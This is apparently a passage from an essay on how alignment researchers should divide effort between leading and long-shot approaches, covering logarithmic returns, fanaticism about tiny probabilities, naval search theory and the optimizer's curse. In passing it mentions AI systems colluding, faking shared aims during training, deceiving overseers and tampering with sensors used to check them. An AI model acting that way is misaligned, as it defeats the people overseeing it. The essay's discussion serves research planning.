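Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay calculates the value of a little more work as the benefit of a solution, multiplied by a tractability factor and divided by z, the effort spent so far. The tractability factor is p / ln(y/z), where p is now the chance of solving the problem before total effort reaches y. Because of the logarithm, a large error in y has little effect on the result. If a problem could need up to 1,000 times the effort spent so far, rather than up to 10 times, the value of the next unit of effort falls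 only to a third. A low p reduces the value proportionally, but so does a large amount of past effort.

Suppose people have spent 1,000 researcher-years on a leading approach with p = 30%, and 20 on a long shot with p = 2%, and that either could take up to 100,000. The next researcher-year has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of completing the leading approach and a 1 in 8,500 chance of completing the long shot. If we ignore the possibility that both succeed, the long shot is worth pursuing as long as its p is above about 1.1%.

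Some evidence suggests that whole fields behave like this. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially, as would happen if each doubling of spending brought a fixed gain. Cotton-Barratt also cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1978 inferred logarithmic returns from the steady pace of first-rate scientific discoveries. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so a field with four times as many contributors had twice as many first-rate ones. Returns diminish more slowly in that case, which gives newcomers less reason to avoid a crowded approach. Cotton-Barratt was unsure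 how well such counts track real progress.

The formula is least reliable for approaches that almost nobody has tried, which matter most here. Taken literally, it implies that the first hour of work on any problem is extremely valuable. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the problem. The reader's example was the COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, yet it was obvious that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not produce and distribute one.

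The essay argues that most problems do not differ enormously in tractability. If doubling the effort gives one problem a 10% chance of being solved, a problem ten times less tractable would need about 1,000 times the effort to reach the same 10%, and probably few solvable problems are that hard. But the essay makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation. Its readers added that neglect can be a warning, because people may be avoiding a problem they have no way to start on. Neglect is therefore a much better reason to work on a long shot that has a concrete first experiment than on one that rests only on the hope that somebody will think of something.

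### Whether tiny probabilities count in full

All these calculations multiply probabilities by values, however small the probabilities are, and many people distrust that step. Often they object to the approach's low chance of being sound, but a 1% chance is not remote, and people insure their houses against less likely events. The chance that one particular researcher makes the difference is far smaller, but it is small on popular approaches too. In the last row of the table, the 151st researcher on the 30% approach has a 0.03% chance of being decisive, or 1 in 3,400. The first researcher on a 2.1% long shot has the same chance, which is why 2.1% is the break-even point. Anyone who rejects the long shot because one person almost certainly won't matter has to reject the popular approach as well.

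The worry then applies to safety research in general. Philosophers often illustrate it with Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can name one so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If the future could contain trillions of lives, an appeal to prevent extinction may seem to work the same way, with the size of the stakes making up for any lack of evidence.

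Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He also points to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a player who maximises expected value would pay any price to play, and would almost certainly end up poor. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the proposal to ignore very small probabilities to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who offered it in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg paradox.

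A summary of Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* lists some proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which most people of that age ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton thinks the choice is subjective within reason. The researcher with a 1 in 3,400 chance is above both numerical thresholds. But if there is only a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe without this research, the researcher's chance falls to 1 in 34,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's.

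Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a different case for sometimes treating a very low probability as zero, which is that evidence is often too coarse to support a precise tiny number. A researcher who cannot tell 2% from 5% has no basis for telling 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. This objection is strong against career estimates that multiply a guessed probability by the number of people who might ever live. It is weaker when someone compares two approaches to the same catastrophe, because the number of future lives then cancels out.

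Ignoring small probabilities also has awkward consequences. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large N. The game is plainly worth playing, because every outcome but two wins money. Yet each outcome has a tiny probability, so a person who ignored all such outcomes would see nothing to gain. Likewise, a research approach might succeed in countless specific ways, each with a negligible probability. A researcher who ignores small probabilities could therefore accept or reject the approach depending on how finely they divide up those ways.

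The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, goes further and accepts the conclusion that most people find absurd. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save a life and spending it on speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible.

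One argument for fanaticism relies on a series of trades. Giving up a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a million times larger seems like an improvement, and so does making the same trade again. After about 13,800 trades, the probability falls below one in a million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either reject one of the trades, though none looks bad, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory faces a problem of this kind. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on things they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

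Wilkinson answers the objection that fanaticism is unbelievable by arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism but doesn't show that fanaticism is true, and people who are bad at judging small probabilities should also distrust their estimates of them. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer a middle position called permissivism, which holds that reason neither requires nor forbids gambling on a small probability of a very large payoff.

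Kosonen argues that the case for reducing extinction risk holds even if people may ignore small probabilities. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they would almost certainly stop it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance and saves the small cost of firing, the asteroid hits. Kosonen suggests that each person should instead ask whether the whole group has a worthwhile chance. By a deliberately cautious estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

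A commenter on the summary found this unsatisfying because a person who cares only about outcomes should compare the options they actually have, and the group's probability is not a feature of any of them. The objection seems right, but it counts more against ignoring small probabilities than against firing at the asteroid. Someone who gives each tiny chance its full weight has a good reason to fire even without considering the group.

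### Wanting to be the one who helps

Another reason some researchers avoid long shots is that they want to be confident their own career did some good. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish this desire from wanting the world to be better, which they regard as true benevolence. The two desires can lead a risk-averse person to different choices.

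Suppose each of 1,000 people can either save one life for certain or take a separate 1% chance of saving 200. Someone who wants to be sure of having helped takes the certain option. If everybody does so, they save 1,000 lives, whereas if everybody gambles, they save 2,000 on average and have a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000. When each person is cautious about their own contribution, the group therefore gets a result that almost nobody who cared about the total would choose. Greaves and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind can lead to a strong form of such collective defeat. These preferences can also lead a person to reject an option that is at least as likely to reach every level of overall good, and more likely to reach some.

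The example favours long shots because the gambles are independent and every success counts. If all 1,000 people gambled on one approach, they would most likely all fail together. Wanting to make a visible personal contribution also makes some practical sense, because people who see no results for years may lose heart and become less likely to succeed. But that desire belongs in the estimate of personal fit, where a researcher can weigh it against everything else.

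### When a chance of harm cancels a chance of help

The argument so far has assumed that, at worst, a research career achieves nothing. But safety research could also make a catastrophe more likely. It could make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, or publicise dangerous ideas. It could also reassure people too much. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Research that lowers the chance from 20% to 4% would then lead the developer to release the system, raising the risk from it from zero to 4%.

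Small chances of harm matter a lot when the chance of helping is also small. In the last row of the table, a long shot breaks even at 2.1%. If working on it also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the leading approach carries no such risk, the break-even rises to 2.8%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it rises to about 9%. An unsound approach can do this harm as easily as a sound one, by absorbing talent or giving false comfort, which is close to what Habryka feared from impact measures. The leading approach can also be the riskier one. Work on today's commercial models is more likely to improve products than abstract theory is, and companies have more reason to do it without outside help. If the leading approach carries the extra 1 in 10,000 risk, the long shot's break-even falls to 1.4%.

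*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* takes the worry much further. After two years of working on AI safety, its author came to doubt that the work was good in expectation at all. One reason is that consequences are hard to foresee. For example, the funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on, and may have helped build a company that raises the risk. Another reason is moral uncertainty, since a surviving humanity might spread factory farming through space. The essay recommends spreading effort across several causes and giving personal fit more weight.

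A commenter replied that the essay moves between two positions. On the first, safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm, so it is still worth doing. On the second, people have no idea which is more likely, so they have no reason to support either the work or its opposite, and the uncertainty cannot justify spreading effort around. The author accepted that the essay was inconsistent and said they felt clueless about whether safety work was good in expectation. They then leaned toward causes with shorter chains of consequences, where an action has less room to backfire.

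Others who have looked closely share some of this doubt. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that when he investigated AI projects for funding, he usually concluded that they were nearly as likely to do harm as good. His work mostly concerned governance, though, where a policy can easily provoke the wrong reaction. Much technical research has a clear benefit and no comparably clear danger. For example, if someone works out what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory, developers can guard against it, and it is hard to see how the analysis would make the world less safe.

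Every alternative, including doing nothing, also has uncertain distant effects. A team that studies the rules of an unfamiliar game for an hour may still choose a bad strategy, but most people would bet on it over a team that never read them. This is a good reply to general doubt but a poor one to a specific danger, such as a result that would also help developers build stronger systems. Researchers can check each project for such dangers and can sometimes remove them by changing what they publish.

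Another reply is that a field can stop a line of research later if it turns out to be harmful, while starting one late is difficult. But people who earn a living from an approach have reasons to keep going, and outsiders may not know enough to overrule them. Turner took years to give up work on impact measures, though it harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

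## How the distribution of success probabilities changes the answer

The break-even probability compares one long shot with one leading approach. A real field has dozens of approaches and may have no leading one. A field where every approach is a long shot calls for a much wider search than a field with one good approach and many poor ones, even if the two fields are equally likely to contain an approach that works.

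### Two fields with the same total chance

Imagine two fields, each with twenty independent approaches. In the even field, every approach has a 2% chance of being sound. In the lopsided field, one approach has a 30% chance and the other nineteen have 0.2% each. The chance that at least one approach is sound is

even field: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2%

lopsided field: 1 − 0.7 × 0.998¹⁹ = 32.6%

Someone who knew only these totals could hardly tell the fields apart, but a newcomer should behave very differently in them. The break-even rule from the previous section is easier to use here in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30% chance is odds of 0.43. A newcomer judges an approach as if everyone on it had failed, and each extra researcher multiplies its odds by e^(−k). A leader and an untouched long shot are therefore equally good when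 the number of people on the leader is

n = (1/k) × ln(leader's odds / long shot's odds)

If k = 0.03, one researcher on a sound approach has about a 3% chance of finding the method. In the even field, every approach has the same odds, so n is zero. Once one person has taken up an approach, a newcomer should rate it at 1.94% and choose an untried one, which is still at 2%. In the lopsided field, the leader's odds are 214 times those of a long shot, so about 179 people should join the leader before a long shot becomes equally attractive.

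| Chance that each rival is sound | Researchers on a 30% leader before a rival is equally good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 2% | 101 |
| 0.2% | 179 |

Because of the logarithm, halving a long shot's odds adds only 23 people to the leading approach. A twofold disagreement about those odds therefore matters a lot in a field of 30 people but much less in a field of 300.

Following the wrong advice is expensive. The next table gives the chance that 100 researchers find a working method.

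| | All 100 on the best approach | Five on each approach |
|---|---|---|
| Even field | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| Lopsided field | 28.5% | 4.7% |

Spreading out nearly triples the chance of success in the even field but cuts it to a sixth in the lopsided one. The lopsided field is also much better for a small community. A hundred people can achieve most of its 33% chance of success, but in the even field they would get only a sixth of the way to 33%, because the chance is divided among twenty places.

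In the even field, a newcomer does better to start a new approach than to join an existing one, but at first the difference is only between 2% and 1.94%. Small practical advantages of working with others can outweigh it. If working alone halves a person's chance of success, newcomers should join an existing approach until it has about 23 people, and only then start another.

### The rule for placing the next researcher

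People who look for lost objects at sea have studied this problem since the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and colleagues in a US Navy research group worked on finding hostile submarines. Koopman (1957) set out the theory in the last of three papers. For each place, the searcher multiplies the chance that the object is there, lowered to reflect any searching already done, by how fast a search would find it if it were there. The searcher then searches the place with the highest product. As that search continues without success, the product falls until it equals the next highest. The searcher then divides the time so that the products for all the places being searched stay equal.

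Koopman assumed that the chance of detection rises with effort z along the curve 1 − e^(−Kz), and the research model uses the same curve. In *Search Theory*, Richardson (1986) reports a result by the mathematician Lawrence Stone that if returns to effort diminish from the start, taking the best next step every time also produces the best overall plan. Researchers can therefore plan this way without knowing in advance how large the field will become.

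In the lopsided field, under the rule, the first 179 people go to the leader, and newcomers after that are divided equally among all twenty approaches. A field of 579 people would have 199 on the leader and 20 on each long shot. Several approaches might be sound, or none, whereas a submarine is in exactly one place, but this difference has little effect on the allocation. If exactly one approach could be sound, the leader would get 167 people before the first long shot got any, instead of 179.

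Under this rule, extra effort should make a search both wider and more thorough. In one of Richardson's examples, the searchers have a best guess about the location, and the probability falls with distance from it along a bell curve. The best plan is to search a disc around the guess. With four times the effort, the disc has twice the area and the searchers cover its centre twice as thoroughly. A growing research field should likewise add approaches while putting more people on those that already seemed most promising.

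How quickly an approach can be tested matters as well as its probability of success. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) considers two equally likely places, one of which takes half as long to search. The quick place gets all the early effort, but in a long search the slow place gets two thirds of the total, because the quick one is soon exhausted. A small field therefore has good reason to try approaches it can test quickly, while a large one has to take on slower work.

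Stone's result requires diminishing returns from the start. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's solution beyond the exponential curve, but an approach that achieves nothing until it has a team doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the first four people on any approach only build tools and learn the subject. If 100 researchers in the even field put five people on each of the twenty approaches, their chance of success is only 1.2%. Putting twenty people on each of five approaches raises it to 3.8%, which is about the best they can do. The need for this preparation is thus a strong argument for narrow search, even when no approach looks better than another.

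### How far to trust the map

Search theory has worked well in practice. In 1968 the US nuclear submarine Scorpion sank in the Atlantic, and Richardson used naval experts' scenarios to draw a probability map of where the wreck might be. According to Samuelson, in *Search Theory*, searchers found it after several months, within 200 yards of the map's most likely cell. Stone, who spent seven weeks on the search ship, later helped to build a planning program for aircraft hunting submarines. The Navy used the program alongside the old manual method for a time, and Stone recalls that aircraft were about twice as likely to find their target when they used the program.

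But the probabilities in such a map are subjective. Koopman himself objected to using subjective probabilities, though Samuelson doubts that anyone could apply the theory without them. Hong shows that the plan that is best by the searcher's own beliefs may not have the best chance of finding the object where it actually is. Hong also proves that in an endless search the plan eventually finds the object, as long as the searcher did not rule out its true location. This is only partly reassuring for safety researchers, because their time may be short and a solution to alignment, unlike a sunken submarine, may not exist.

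Suppose a researcher thinks the even field and the lopsided one are equally likely, and knows which approach would lead if the field were lopsided. About 91 people should then join that approach before anyone starts another, because it has most of the chance of success even for someone who is only half convinced that it is special.

A community could instead let half its members follow each plan. Hong compares the two methods and finds that combining the beliefs first is always better as judged by the planners' own beliefs, though combining the plans can actually turn out better. If 50 of 100 researchers work on the leading approach and the other 50 spread evenly over all twenty, their overall chance of success is about 14%, against about 15% if everyone works on the leading approach. If the approaches turn out to be equally promising, splitting gives them a 4.3% chance instead of 1.9%. A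 cautious funder might well accept the loss of one percentage point for that protection.

### Approaches that fail together

The twenty approaches so far were independent. Suppose instead that there is a two in three chance that the whole problem is hopeless, in which case nothing works, and that otherwise each approach has a 6% chance. Each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is sound falls from 33.2% to

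⅓ × (1 − 0.94²⁰) = 23.7%

The case for breadth holds even if the whole problem may be hopeless. If it is hopeless, the choice of approach makes no difference, so researchers should choose as though it were solvable. Each approach then has the same 6% chance of success, and researchers should still spread out. The possibility that the problem is hopeless is a reason to consider leaving the field, but not a reason to prefer one approach within it.

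The advice does change when some approaches share a weakness and others do not. Suppose five approaches all rest on an assumption that has a 4% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an independent 50% chance of being sound, so each has a 2% chance overall, like any approach in the even field. But if a thorough effort on one of them fails, the chance for each of the other four drops to about 1%, while approaches that don't rest on the assumption stay at 2%. The chance that at least one of the five is sound is only 3.9%, compared with 9.6% for five independent approaches. A field with many approaches may therefore be much narrower than it seems if most of them rest on the same few assumptions.

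*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven alignment techniques for such shared weaknesses. It considers seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as AI systems colluding with each other, or a system learning early in training to pretend that it shares its makers' aims. Dung and Mai judged that training on AI feedback and training a strong system under a weaker supervisor are vulnerable to the same six conditions. Training on human feedback, which is standard for today's language models, is vulnerable to five of those six.

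A better pair is debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that represent concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness both clearly have is that a system might generalise dangerously from its safety training. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai think developers would be reluctant to use it because it would probably perform less well.

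Dung and Mai's arithmetic shows why shared weaknesses matter. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the leading ones, even if it fails more often. The argument is sound, but the classification behind it is tentative, as they acknowledge. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as free of the risks of deception and collusion, but they say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a weakness without always failing together, so counting shared weaknesses does not measure how correlated their failures are.

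### Parts that must all work

These calculations all assume that one success is enough. Safety might require several, such as a way to give a system the right aims and a way to check that it has them. If so, the case for working on the less likely part is much stronger.

Suppose a plan needs two parts. One has a 60% chance of being sound and the other 5%, so the plan has at most a 3% chance. With a researchers on the likely part and b on the unlikely one, the chance of success is

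0.60 × 0.05 × (1 − e^(−ka)) × (1 − e^(−kb))

The two probabilities only multiply the result by a fixed amount, so they don't affect how best to divide the researchers. With k = 0.03 and 100 people, an equal split gives a 1.8% chance of success. An 80 to 20 split in favour of the likely part gives 1.2%, and putting everyone on the likely part gives no chance. A part with a 5% chance should get as many people as a part with a 60% chance, because neither is useful without the other. If one part is further along, the next person should join the other part.

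Positive correlation lowers the chance that at least one of several alternatives succeeds, but raises the chance that all of several required parts succeed. If three alternatives each have a 50% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% if they are independent and 50% if they all succeed or all fail together. For three required parts with the same individual chances, the same change from independence to full correlation raises the chance that all succeed from 12.5% to 50%.

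An advocate could abuse this argument by calling a favourite long shot an essential part of the solution. To make the case honestly, they would have to show that the other parts are useless without it and that nothing likelier could replace it. The whole plan also has to compete with other plans. In the lopsided field, for example, the same 100 people would have a 28.5% chance of success if they worked on the leading approach.

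### Heavy tails

People often defend wide search by saying that research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare successes account for most of the total value. Value might be distributed this way, since one sound approach might remove a thousand times as much risk as another. Success probabilities can't be heavy-tailed in the same way, because no probability exceeds 1. If the leading approach has a 30% chance of being sound, an undiscovered approach can be at most about 3.3 times as likely to be sound.

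When approaches vary in value, trying more of them raises the value of the best one found, and how fast it rises depends on the shape of the distribution. The table below gives values for the normal distribution (the bell curve) in standard deviations above the average. Values for the exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, are in multiples of its average, and values for the Pareto distribution are in multiples of its minimum. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a value exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

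| Distribution | Expected best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Exponential | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 5.7 | 18 | 56 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 86 | 690 | 5,600 |

For the normal distribution, the best of n draws grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, so it hardly improves after the first few dozen draws. For the exponential, it grows with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3. For the Pareto, it grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so ten times as many draws make the best one about three times as good when α is 2 and about eight times as good when α is 1.1.

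In an online discussion of how alignment researchers should divide their work, a commenter reported simulating draws from a heavy-tailed distribution and finding that the expected best grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. That would be a strong argument for breadth, because the hundredth approach would add as much as the tenth. The formula gives this result only when α is close to 1, which is an extreme tail. At α = 2, which most people would still call heavy-tailed, doubling the number of approaches improves the expected best by only about 41%. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite, and a simulation's results depend heavily on how long it runs. The commenter did not say which distribution the simulation used, so the result shows that strong returns to breadth are possible, but not that safety research has them.

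The value of an approach also has a ceiling, because no approach can remove more than all of the risk. Suppose the least useful approach removes 0.01% of the risk and α is 1.1. Without a ceiling, the expected best of 1,000 approaches would remove 56% of the risk, but much of that average comes from impossible approaches that remove more than 100%. With the ceiling, the best of 1,000 would remove 16%, the best of 100 would remove 2.9%, and the best of 10 about 0.5%, so searching widely still helps a great deal. The ceiling matters more if typical approaches are already quite useful, because no approach can be more than ten times better than one that removes a tenth of the risk.

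A more serious limit is that a field benefits only from approaches it develops far enough to work. If every approach were sound, 100 researchers with k = 0.03 would complete on average 0.95 approaches by all working on one, 2.3 by spreading over five, 2.8 by spreading over twenty, and 2.96 by each working alone on a different one. Going from five approaches to twenty improves the expected best by only about a fifth, even when α is 1.1. Heavy tails favour breadth most when researchers can tell with little work which approaches are worth developing, because they can then look at many without developing them all.

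### Why the apparent leader is probably overrated

Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they have to work from estimates, and the approach with the highest estimate tends to be overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, because an overrated approach is more likely to have the highest estimate.

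*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a simple case from a textbook. If several options are all worth zero and the errors in estimating them follow a bell curve, the best-looking of three options will seem to be worth about 0.85 standard deviations more than it is, and the best-looking of thirty about two. The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because errors are then less likely to decide the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the simulated figures in their paper, but this pattern remained.

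The curse can make equally promising approaches look very different. Suppose twenty approaches each have a 2% chance of success, and the estimates of those chances are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The highest estimate will be about 12% on average. Compared with an approach correctly rated at 2%, that estimate would seem to justify putting about 62 people on the top-rated approach, even though both are equally likely to succeed. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 4.5, the highest will average about 25%.

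Errors this large are plausible in questions about catastrophe. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies the same reasoning to rankings of threats to humanity, where experts disagree by orders of magnitude. It argues that such a ranking is likely to overestimate the threats at the top.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected before studying that particular option. The revised value is

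centre + s × (estimate − centre), where s = 1 / (1 + (E/T)²)

Here the centre is the value of a typical option, E is the typical size of the errors, and T is how much the options truly differ. If the errors are small compared with the true differences, s is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves. If the errors are much larger, s is close to zero and the estimate gives almost no information about the option's true value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author published a paper with much the same method a year after Smith and Winkler's, and that other researchers have cited that paper three times in the two decades since.

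For probabilities, it makes sense to shrink the natural logarithm of the odds, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose researchers estimate that in the lopsided field, the leader has a 30% chance of success and each long shot has a 0.2% chance. They would have expected 2% from a typical approach, and they think their errors are as large as the true differences, so s is 0.5.

| | Estimate | Log-odds | Log-odds after shrinking | Revised probability |
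|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30% | −0.85 | −2.37 | 8.6% |
| Typical approach | 2% | −3.89 | −3.89 | 2% |
| Long shot | 0.2% | −6.21 | −5.05 | 0.6% |

The number of people who should join the leading approach before anyone tries a long shot is the gap between the two approaches' log-odds divided by k. Shrinking the estimates halves that gap, so the number falls from 179 to (5.05 − 2.37) / 0.03, or about 89. It would be 143 if s were 0.8, and 36 if s were 0.2. Researchers should therefore spread out sooner the less they trust their ability to rank approaches. A different centre would change the revised probabilities but not these numbers, as long as all the estimates are equally unreliable.

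The correction does not change the ranking of approaches whose estimates are equally unreliable. The approach that looks best is still the best bet for the first researcher. The case for breadth is that later researchers face diminishing returns.

When some estimates are much less reliable than others, accounting for the difference can change how the options rank. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine could be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest of them was 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine, so the box labeled 50 was the best choice.

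titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated the same problem for charities. Fifteen well-studied charities and fifteen speculative ones were equally good on average, but the errors for the speculative ones were four times as large. Choosing the highest estimate led to a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and picked the best-looking of the others would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The formula gave s = 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With those corrections, the simulated donor chose a well-studied charity 90% of the time and did better than with any simpler rule.

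This is a good argument against the most exciting long shots. Suppose enthusiasts give a new approach a 10% chance, with s = 0.2 because there is so little evidence, while the 30% leader is well studied and has s = 0.8. With a centre of 2%, the leader's estimate falls to 19% and the new approach's to 2.8%. The number of people who must already be working on the leader for the new approach to be equally attractive rises from 45 to 70. But thin evidence is also a reason to doubt a long shot's critics. If they give an approach a 0.2% chance on equally thin evidence, the correction raises it to 1.3%, and the number needed on the leader falls from 179 to 97.

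titotal's simulation assumed that both kinds of charity were equally good and equally varied. If the speculative options truly differ from each other more than the well-studied ones do, they deserve less shrinking. Heavy-tailed true values also weaken the curse, because the best option may be so far ahead that ordinary errors cannot hide it, while heavy-tailed errors make the curse worse.

E and T are hard to find in practice because nobody can observe the true probabilities, and the spread of the estimates mixes real differences with mistakes. If the errors are independent of the true values, the square of that spread is T² + E², so anyone who knows E can work out T. Researchers could learn something about E by having several people rate the same approach without consulting each other, though this would miss any mistake they all make. Mistakes that raise or lower every estimate equally don't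 change the ranking, and titotal warns that people who ignore shared errors will correct too much.

Because of difficulties like these, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, does not apply a general correction. It relies mainly on close scrutiny of its top candidates and adjusts particular estimates where the evidence is weak. The estimated gain in income from treating children for parasitic worms, for example, rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment, so GiveWell multiplies it by 0.13. Safety researchers who apply the formula to a long shot usually lack even a single experiment and have to guess both the probability and how wrong that guess might be.

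## What researchers believe about the distribution and why they disagree

Because nobody can observe an approach's chance of success, researchers tend to infer it from their view of what makes alignment difficult. Some think nearly all current work avoids the part that matters. Others think many approaches each remove a little of the risk. Some think the best ideas are ones hardly anyone has tried, and others think an approach's chances depend on how difficult alignment turns out to be. Each view implies a different distribution, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still give a newcomer opposite advice.

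### Plans that miss the hard part

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the field's main proposals and concluded that almost none of them addressed the central problem. He expects an AI system's abilities to start working at some point across a wide range of new domains, while the good behaviour its makers trained into it does not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. He compares it to human evolution, which selected people for having children but produced a species intelligent enough to invent birth control.

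Soares asks whether each plan would solve this problem if it achieved its own aims. Owen Cotton-Barratt, for example, had proposed making AI systems truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, which are just carbon atoms in a regular arrangement. Truth is much harder to define, he argues, so the plan would work only if the problem it is meant to solve were already solved.

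Soares makes a similar objection to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in which researchers train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deception. After a sharp left turn, the first system's concepts might change so fast that the second can no longer read them. If the second system keeps up, it has become just as capable, and people then have to keep it honest as well. The engineer Eric Drexler would avoid the problem by dividing AI into narrow services. Soares expects that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain the whole problem.

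A few approaches pass Soares's test. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hopes that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to understand even an alien mind's concepts. Soares doubts this but considers Wentworth's approach an attempt to solve the real problem. He also wants much more interpretability research, though he expects it mainly to help some other plan succeed.

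On this view, most approaches have almost no chance and a few have a small chance. A newcomer should therefore imagine their project succeeding completely, and look for another if the hard part would remain unsolved. Soares says solving the hard part is necessary but not sufficient, and he also endorses work on other real problems.

This argument depends on the sharp left turn. Soares imagines critics calling him overconfident and suggesting that a little cleverness during training might be enough, and he answers that saying "maybe it's easy" doesn't solve anything. That is true, but it doesn't justify near-zero probabilities for everyone else's research. Someone who is 70% sure of the sharp left turn, and who would give debate a 20% chance without it, should still give debate at least 6%. The view would lose support if systems became far more capable in many new domains and their trained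 behaviour carried over each time. That could not refute it, though, because the turn might still come later.

### Searching under the streetlight

*The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's essay of December 2024, opens with an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man search for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes the man admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is searching here because this is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers similarly work on problems where progress is easy, rather than on the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given and tries to explain how it happened.

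His main explanation is selection. Alice spends a few months on ELK, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year half of those still on hard problems and a tenth of those still on easy ones give up. After three years, about 13 people remain on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones. About 85% of the field then works on easy problems, although equal numbers started on each.

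Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, another newcomer to ELK, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting them. She sees no starting point, goes back to something easier within seconds, and only afterwards finds a reason for doing so. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says do see starting points, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

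The selection argument is plausible, but it doesn't show what the work is worth because, as Wentworth concedes, the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones. The story about Carol is harder to test. He expects researchers who lose one justification to find another, so any defence of their work can look like a rationalisation. One reader objected that Wentworth should be able to convince the reader's friends that their research was doomed if his case were as strong as he thinks, and was fairly sure he could not.

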